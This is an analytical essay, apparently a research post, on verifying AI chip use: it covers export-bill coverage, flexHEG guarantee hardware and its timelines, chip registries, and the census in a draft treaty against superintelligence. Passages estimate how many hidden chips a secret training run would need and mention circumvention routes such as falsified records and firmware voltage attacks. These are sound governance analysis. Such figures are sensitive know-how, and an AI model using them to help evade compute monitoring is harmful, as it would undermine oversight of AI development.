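The exemption for chips in the United States reduces coverage far more than smuggling and Chinese production combined. If the same rule applied to American data centers, p would be between 86% and 95%. The gap is less serious for the US government, because most of the missing chips belong to a few large companies on its territory, which it could order to report. But it is very serious for an international halt, because China would want evidence about American chips above all, and a record under this Act would omit them while covering almost all others.

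### Chips exported since the bill's introduction

Between mid-May 2025 and early December 2026, makers sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 41 million H100s. This estimate uses yearly totals of 13 million for 2025 and 35 million for 2026, and assumes that sales grew steadily within each year. Of this computing power, 72% stayed in the United States and 5% came from Chinese makers. The remaining chips, equivalent to about 9 million H100s, went abroad, including those that smugglers later diverted. Many of these chips are at least twice as powerful as an H100, so there are probably 4 to 5 million individual chips.

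If Congress had passed the original bill on the day it was introduced, the 180-day deadline would have fallen in November 2025, and the rule would have covered nearly 8 million of the 9 million chips. As things stand, none of the 9 million needs a security mechanism until its owner ships it to another country or passes it to a new user. Depending on sales, another 8 to 20 million will probably join them during 2027, before Commerce's deadline under the new text. The foreign chips sold between the bill's introduction and that deadline could have more computing power than all the AI chips in the world had at the end of 2025.

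## Chips with built-in verification hardware: how long before they replace the old ones

The Chip Security Act would rely on audits, company statements and location checks. These work with existing chips, but they don't show what a chip has computed. The most ambitious proposals for proving what a chip has computed need hardware that current AI chips lack. Engineers would have to develop that hardware before chips containing it could start to replace old ones, and buyers would keep adding chips without it in the meantime.

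### How a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would work

The best known of these proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, much smaller chip called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, so it could read the data and instructions passing in either direction.

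Suppose a company has to show that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The guarantee processor beside each chip counts the operations the chip performs for the training run. The processors exchange their counts in messages that outsiders cannot alter, add them up and sign a certificate that the total was below the limit. The company can give this certificate to a regulator or a foreign government without revealing the exact total, the training data or the model. Guarantee processors could also certify a chip's approximate location or a model's score on a safety test.

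The guarantee processor could repeat some of a chip's calculations to catch false reports of the chip's work. Petrie and Aarne (2025) calculate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that double-checking one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

The enclosure protects the secret key that the guarantee processor uses to sign. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the key. The circuit could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. Where inspectors can visit, a simpler enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough. The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run above a set size. It could stop the AI chip from working if the owner failed to install an update every three months or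 so.

### The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such hardware to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Once the new chips are on sale, they expect another 2.7 to 3.9 years to pass before the older generation is no longer useful for frontier development:

shortest time = 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

longest time = 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The timeline starts when manufacturers begin active work on the verification hardware. If they began in January 2027, chips without it would drop out of frontier development between September 2030 and the end of 2034.

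The estimate of 1 to 4 years is rough because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. Petrie and Aarne mention sources that put a major change of architecture at three years from design to rollout. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) gives 18 to 24 months for a typical project, from the start of design to installation in a data center. One year is therefore realistic only for a change small enough to fit into a design already under way. AI tools may shorten the design work, but *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) warns that finishing a design task faster does not necessarily mean delivering a physical chip faster. A factory still has to make the chip, and engineers still have to test it.

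Petrie and Aarne take the 2.7 to 3.9 years from Epoch AI. The numbers match two medians in Epoch AI's study of how long chips stay at the frontier: the 3.9 years for designs from the V100 onwards, and 2.7 years for all the designs it assessed. The lower number includes designs from before large-scale training, so 3.9 is the better guide to the future. (Beside the estimate, Petrie and Aarne print Epoch AI's chart of Nvidia's computing power by generation, which measures shares of the stock instead.)

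However, Petrie and Aarne count these years from the launch of the new generation, whereas Epoch AI counts them from the release of the old chip. For example, if Nvidia releases its last conventional chip in January 2028 and its first with a guarantee processor in January 2029, a conventional chip with the median frontier life of 3.9 years leaves the frontier in late 2031, 2.9 years after its successor's launch. If Nvidia launches a generation every one to two years, the wait after the new chip's launch is 1.9 to 2.9 years. But half of all designs outlast the median, and the longest-lived of the newer ones lasted 4.5 years, which would make the wait up to 3.5 years. With these corrections the total is 2.9 to 7.5 years, so the original range is somewhat long at the lower end and about right at the upper end.

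Slower growth would lengthen the wait, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, because old chips lose importance mainly when buyers add many more new ones. They cite 2.3-fold annual growth in Nvidia's installed computing power. At that rate, if no chips are retired, old chips would make up about 11% of installed computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. With 1.5-fold annual growth, it would take 5.5 and 8 years to reach those shares, or 6.5 to 12 years in total once development time is included.

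Under the middle estimate of chip lifetimes, roughly four fifths or more of the old chips would still work at the end of Petrie and Aarne's replacement period.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. The 2027 target now looks unachievable. Researchers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post whose estimates start from early 2026, reports that no flexHEG project was active. Even a one-year effort that began today would not produce the first chips until the end of 2027.

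### What other estimates count as finished

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security, including the time they take to "saturate the compute stock", but does not define saturation. Suppose it means 90% of the stock, and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. By the coverage formula, new chips would take about 2.5 years to reach that share, even if every chip sold has the hardware. The five-year estimate then leaves about 2.5 years for development, which is plausible. The two-year estimate leaves no time for development, so it would require a finished design or a much lower share.

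*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the feasibility study of April 2026, allows slightly more time for replacement than Petrie and Aarne do. It gives 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", a total of 5.5 to 8 years, which it rounds up to "6 to 8+ years". If every chip sold had the hardware from the first day and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, old chips would make up less than 3% of the stock after four years. The four-year deployment period therefore either allows for gradual adoption or assumes slower growth.

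The study attributes both figures to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The report's summary estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years of technical effort to make the hardware secure enough, but it gives no figure for deployment. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives 4 to 8 years for developing fully tamper-proof hardware, not including deployment, based on its reading of a table in the same report. The extra four years may therefore have been development time in the original. The deployment figure deserves less weight than the development figure, which is well sourced.

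| Source | Development | Replacement | Total | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Older chips no longer useful at the frontier |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Not given separately | Not given separately | 2–5 years | New chips saturate the stock |
| CNAS | 1.5–4 years | None | – | Hardware secure enough to use |
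| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | Sufficiently widespread deployment |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years | New chips throughout major data centers |

The blog post's development range is its reading of the CNAS report's range, minus one year to account for recent progress. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the flexHEG reports, and the other works in the table cite one or both. None of the estimates extends to the point when the old chips have stopped working.

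### Adding hardware to chips already in use

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers major redesigns less promising because they could take several years to reach production, and each delay enlarges the pool of chips without verification hardware. It calls methods that can be retrofitted "especially valuable".

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it would take 1 to 3 years to design, build and test a secure processor and enclosure for existing chips or servers. It also estimates that one version of the flexHEG could be ready for retrofitting in under two years. It is unclear whether either estimate includes the time to install the hardware across the stock of chips.

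Petrie and Aarne describe several places where a guarantee processor could go:

- It could plug into a spare expansion slot and read the AI chip's memory from there. A sophisticated owner might be able to feed it false readings.
- It could replace the network card, through which a chip exchanges data with other servers. This is a good position for observing large training runs, and Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia systems.
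- It could replace the module that manages the server. That module is easy to swap and can measure power use, but the main flow of data does not pass through it.

Wherever it is installed, an added part is easier to disconnect than one built into the AI chip, so the retrofit would also need a secure enclosure.

Changing only the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions, would be faster still. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes firmware that makes a chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new license. Its rough estimate is three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. But many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer would have to cooperate. An attacker who has the chip may be able to load unauthorized firmware by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks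 the signature.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about methods that use the same chip to do the work and to verify it. It expects them to have flaws that would take a major effort to repair, possibly replacing millions of chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If a retrofit cost 5% as much, it would come to $6 billion. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would bear about a 5% increase in costs to satisfy regulations. The 2025 report prefers keeping the verification equipment separate from the AI chips, which would also avoid waiting for a new generation of chips.

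The labor needed for retrofitting seems manageable. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, which is 2.5 million servers at eight chips per server. If a technician could fit ten servers a day, a thousand technicians would need about 250 working days. Knowing which buildings to send them to would be harder, especially for chips that have changed hands.

### Starting the registry before the hardware is ready

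A registry needs only a serial number, an owner and a location for each chip, so it does not have to wait for this engineering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip registries as achievable in the near term without fundamental research, but says flexHEGs still need research and development. It recommends that countries start agreeing on registry standards now.

Suppose manufacturers begin work on chips with verification hardware in January 2027 and chip sales grow 1.5-fold a year, the slower of the two growth cases used earlier. If the work takes one year, the world will have about 107 million H100-equivalents without the hardware when the new chips go on sale. If it takes four years, there will be about 480 million, before subtracting retired chips. A registry that opened in January 2028 would list nearly 375 million of them by then.

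Once retrofit hardware is available, a government could order owners of the registered chips to install it, starting with the largest clusters, and send inspectors to check a sample. It would still have to find the other 107 million, unregistered chips, for instance through a census. If the hardware takes longer to develop, more of the chips that need a retrofit will already be in the registry.

A registry would remain useful after the new chips arrived. CNAS says that on-chip mechanisms need a way to track who owns the chips, and inspections where tampering is a concern. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner who wanted to tamper with a few hundred chips might report them lost. With a registry, inspectors could compare that owner's reported losses with those of other owners. But the registry could not show what the chips had computed, so an agreement that limited training would still need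 inspectors, verification hardware or both.

### Could an early design lock in its weaknesses?

One objection to moving quickly is that governments might commit to a poor design. Petrie and colleagues concede that early flexHEGs may have to settle for weaker security and simpler rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns against fitting mechanisms too closely to today's most common chips, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have their own chip projects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* advises governments to fund immature mechanisms before writing laws that depend on them.

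Early hardware could also be too sensitive. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm every hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about three a day. If each false alarm permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would lose about a thousand working chips a year.

Petrie and colleagues answer the objection by making the firmware and the rules updatable, so that governments could correct mistakes and respond to new risks. CNAS proposes introducing the hardware in stages, starting with firmware updates on exported chips, then chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally chips that resist it.

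Updates can fix a badly written rule or a programming error, but not a weak enclosure. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around SGX, a security feature that Intel built into its processors. If a generation of AI chips had a physical flaw, most of those chips would still be in use four years later. That is a good reason to test the enclosures before requiring them on every chip.

Uncertainty about verification hardware is a much weaker reason to delay a registry than to delay the hardware itself, because governments can change what a registry records without touching the chips. They could start by recording serial numbers and later add each chip's type of guarantee processor and enclosure. If someone then found a way to open one type of enclosure without triggering its sensors, the registry would show which chips had it and who owned them.

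## Counting the chips that already exist: the census in a draft treaty on superintelligence

A government that opens its registry late could try to catch up with a census of the chips that already exist. If a census could find nearly all of them, a year's delay would do little more than make the count longer, and the case for starting early would be much weaker.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that depends on a census of existing AI chips. Its four authors, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that the political will for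 the treaty does not exist yet.

### What the treaty would require

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². The upper limit is low, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it by mid-2025.

To make these limits enforceable, Article V covers every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country must locate and inventory these clusters, bring them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit, and submit a register of the chips' types, numbers, locations and connections, with serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving a chip requires 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Owners keep their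 chips, and large data centers can stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely.

Article VI would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, so the treaty would combine a census with a registry of new chips. Scher and colleagues would keep the census even if new chips soon far outnumbered the old ones, because they think the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the stock. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since the Chinese and American governments would each assume the other was hiding chips.

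Groups of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer may stay outside the declared facilities. An appendix to the draft shows why the line is there, and gives a timetable for finding everything above it:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time needed for 10²⁴ operations | Date for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
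| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. Except for the largest clusters, the dates roughly match when a cluster would finish one banned run if it started on the treaty's first day.

The last stage conflicts with Article V, which allows 120 days for every cluster above 16. This is partly because owners can report clusters faster than authorities can find them. In the appendix's timeline, owners would have reported all covered clusters by day 100, and the authorities would then spend up to two years tracking down the small ones. The 120 days are therefore better understood as a legal deadline than as a forecast of when a census would be complete.

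Scher and colleagues also want governments to be monitoring all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. A government with no records of these clusters by then would probably miss the early dates in the timetable.

### How complete a census could be

In the third flexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie propose a census to deal with the chips that lack guarantee processors when the new hardware arrives. They think it could reach very high coverage relatively easily because chip makers have records of their sales, and a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of the chips in a limited number of large data centers. Export controls also require these companies to keep records.

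Concentrated ownership is the best of these reasons, because a government could account for most of the world's AI computing power by ordering the five largest owners to report. Chipmakers' records are nearly as useful, but the first buyer may be a company that builds servers and resells them, so Scher and colleagues would also collect records from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Export paperwork is the least useful because most chips never leave the United States.

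*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used public data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

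Epoch AI's researchers cannot compel anyone to answer, so a government that can demand sales records and punish false ones should get well beyond 78%. It would also need to learn which buildings the chips are in. Epoch AI had identified sites for only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites. Once a government knows who owns the chips, it can ask the owner where they are. Looking for the buildings directly works for the largest sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten find that it becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

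Aarne and Petrie admit that perfect coverage would be very difficult. A government might press companies under its control to falsify their records, and nobody could conclusively rule out a secret state data center. They expect the census to reduce the missing computing power to about what people could get from other marginal sources, such as gaming chips. They don't put a number on "very high" coverage. With 20 million chips, 95% coverage leaves a million missing, while 99.9% leaves 20,000.

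Arms control offers some precedents. The countries that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 gave each other inventories of their largest warships, and American and Soviet negotiators agreed in 1991 to exchange the locations of their strategic weapons. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Racks of servers are much easier to overlook than battleships, though, and Scher and colleagues, who cite both cases, caution that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to such a measure, not that it would work for AI.

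### What a census can recover after a delay

Suppose a cloud company buys 20,000 chips in June 2027, when no registry exists, and a government begins a census in 2029. Nvidia still has the invoice, the company still has the chips, and an inspector can read the serial numbers, so the census can register almost all of them despite the delay. Because large companies buy most chips and tend to keep them, a census could find most of the chips that a late registry misses.

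That is a serious objection to the claim that each year of delay does lasting damage. In the slower of the growth cases used earlier, makers sell 52 million H100-equivalents in 2027. A later census that found 95% of them would miss 2.6 million, the same number that a registry open in 2027 would miss if sellers failed to register 5% of their chips. An early registry is worth more than a census only if it misses fewer chips, or if the two together find chips that either would miss alone.

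Both conditions probably hold. Fewer than 20 factories make new cutting-edge chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart in 2024. Finding existing chips depends on owners' reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and Scher and Thiergart consider this less reliable than controlling chips at production. If a registry and a census each missed a random 5% of the 52 million chips, only 0.25%, or 130,000, would escape both. The real figure would be higher, because a smuggler who avoids one will try to avoid the other.

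Some information is much harder to recover later. The clearest case is a chip that has passed through several dealers and owners who did not have to report the sales. Investigators cannot easily look for the chip itself, because from a distance it looks like any other computer equipment.

Scrapped chips cause a less obvious problem. Makers will have sold roughly 55 million H100-equivalents by January 2027. If 1% of them have broken and their owners threw them away without keeping a record, a census will come up about 550,000 short of the sales figures, even if every owner is honest. A suspicious rival cannot tell whether the missing chips are in a landfill or in a secret data center. A registry that recorded each chip's retirement would have shown that they were scrapped. The treaty's rule on broken chips would prevent new gaps of this kind, but it could not account for chips scrapped before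 the rule took effect.

Earlier records are also easier to trust. If a company gives its sales figures to a regulator in 2027 and its government orders it to falsify them in 2030, the two versions will differ, whereas a company that first reports in 2030 has no earlier version to compare. An early registry would therefore reduce the risk of falsified records that worries Aarne and Petrie, though it would not help if a government had falsified them from the beginning.

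These losses are all temporary, because a missing chip no longer matters once it stops working. Under the middle estimate of chip lifetimes, a gap in the records from 2027 would be a problem until well into the 2030s and then fade.

A late start also makes the census harder to finish. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement reliably tracks new chips, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when a country joins; otherwise they have to keep searching indefinitely. At the 2026 rate of sales, makers deliver about 11.5 million H100-equivalents in 120 days, the time the draft treaty allows for the whole census.

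Scher and Thiergart wanted governments to start tracking existing chips long before any treaty. In November 2024 they listed this among the measures that need an early start, along with tracking the supply chain and developing flexHEGs. They suggested closely tracking resales of H100s during 2025 and requiring large cloud companies to report where their AI data centers are. They also proposed tax incentives for universities and startups to keep their chips in large data centers, which would leave fewer places to inspect.

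At the time, the world had fewer than 7 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of today's stock. Most of the measures were modest, and tracking resales would have preserved the records that are hardest to reconstruct in a later census. Scher and colleagues also think that retrofitting verification hardware could take one to two years if governments already know where the chips are.

### How small a remainder would be safe

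A census will always miss some chips, so a government needs to know how many can safely go uncounted. It can estimate this by calculating how many chips a secret project would need to train a model of a given size.

At its peak, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs keep chips waiting for data part of the time, so assume that a project gets 40% of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip then performs

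10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips.

A census that covered 99% of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would miss 150,000, about five times the 29,000 this project needs. With all 150,000, the project could finish in 19 days. By January 2027 the stock will be about 55 million, and a census would have to cover 99.95% of it to miss fewer than 29,000.

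Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips, and noted that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user replied that the statement concerns most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

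The worry is reasonable, but 29,000 hidden chips would not be enough to produce a rival to Claude. The project would also need Anthropic's training methods and data, or equally good ones, and more chips for experiments before the final training run.

Some of the assumptions could easily make the inspectors' job look easier than it is. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 12,000 chips would be enough. A project that took a year but otherwise matched the original assumptions would need 8,000.

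The inspectors' main advantage is that missing chips are unlikely to be in one place. If 150,000 chips are spread among 1,500 owners with 100 each, nobody has a cluster that could complete the run in a reasonable time. The most important number is therefore the size of the largest group of unregistered chips that one organization controls or can link together, which may be far below the total. A census finds the large clusters first, so it is more useful than one would expect from its coverage figure. Koopmanschap and Barten treat their million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and the true figure is probably much lower. Better methods for training across distant sites would reduce the inspectors' advantage.

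The number of chips that can safely go uncounted also depends on the limit a government wants to enforce. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the run in the example, so a project could exceed it in 100 days with about 290 chips. No census could be guaranteed to find every group of 290 chips in the world. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They rely on whistleblowers, interviews and short-notice inspections to make up for what the count misses.

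### Better algorithms and aging chips

The number of chips a project needs also falls every year as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of a threefold reduction per year, the low end of the range Barnett cites. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

Meanwhile, old chips wear out, which reduces what the remainder can do. The table below compares the two effects, using the middle estimate of chip lifetimes. The third column shows how much the remainder can do compared with the start, and the last shows how many H100s could match, in 100 days, what 10²⁶ operations achieve now.

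| Years from the start | Old chips still working | Training capacity of the remainder | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 97% | 9 times | 3,200 |
| 3 | 92% | 25 times | 1,100 |
| 4 | 84% | 68 times | 360 |
| 5 | 71% | 173 times | 120 |

Even after seven years, when nearly two thirds of the chips have stopped working, the surviving chips could do almost 800 times as much as the full remainder could at the start. Nobody knows whether algorithms will keep improving at this rate for so long, and a halt that stopped large training runs would probably slow their improvement. But wear over the first five years offsets an improvement of only about 7% a year, so the rate would have to fall very far before wear could keep pace.

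The draft treaty tries to slow algorithmic progress by banning research into more efficient training. Suppose the ban works fairly well and algorithms improve by only 20% a year. The remainder can then do 1.8 times as much after five years as at the start, and 1.3 times as much after seven, so its capacity eventually declines instead of growing by a factor of hundreds. A single leak or discovery could undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years' progress at the rate expected without a ban, and another such advance might come with little warning.

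At threefold progress a year, cutting the number of chips still missing to a third gives a government one more year before they are as dangerous as the full number would have been. A census that reduced 55 million unregistered H100-equivalents to one million would give it more than three and a half years. Opening the registry in January 2028 instead of January 2027 loses about ten months if sales grow fast, because the unregistered stock at the start is 2.6 times as large. A good census could therefore make up for the delay several times over in the total number of chips registered, but it would be much less able to find chips that had passed to unknown owners in the meantime.

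### When governing new chips is enough

Some researchers see little need to find the old chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) considers how to make open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, safer. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would require new AI chips to carry verification hardware such as flexHEGs. Old chips would remain outside the system for years, which Gomes calls a genuine limitation but not a fatal one. Gomes argues that effective governance "must govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem", and expects the uncovered share to shrink as new chips spread.

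Gomes compares this to the phase-outs of leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals, in which governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a transition of several years. The comparison works where harm adds up from many small sources. One old refrigerator does little damage to the ozone layer, and the total damage falls as owners replace theirs. If the aim is to make most AI developers accountable and evasion more expensive, governments can treat old chips the same way.

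Some of the misuse that concerns Gomes, such as removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, takes so little computing power that neither a registry nor a census would prevent it.

Aarne and Petrie, who want a census, give a stronger reason why some missing chips may be tolerable. Better algorithms help owners of large clusters as well as owners of small ones. Companies with the most chips should therefore stay ahead, and they can use their more capable models to defend against what others build. On this view, an agreement needs to govern the most capable models of the day and can drop the fixed limits of earlier years. A registry of new chips could then be enough, because old chips make up a shrinking share of the total.

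This argument fails under a halt. If governments stop the leading companies from training larger models, the frontier stays where it is, and a secret project with old chips can catch up. The defenders would have no newer models to rely on. Scher and colleagues also believe that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so they cannot accept a system that prevents most violations but misses a few. If the aim is to prevent every violation, they are right that a registry of new chips is not enough.

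A government may not know which aim it will have. It could start in 2027 with rules for new chips, as Gomes recommends, and decide three years later that it wants a halt. It would then need a census. The chips sold since 2027 would already be in its registry, but to count the older ones it would have to reconstruct three more years of resales and scrapping than if it had counted them in 2027.
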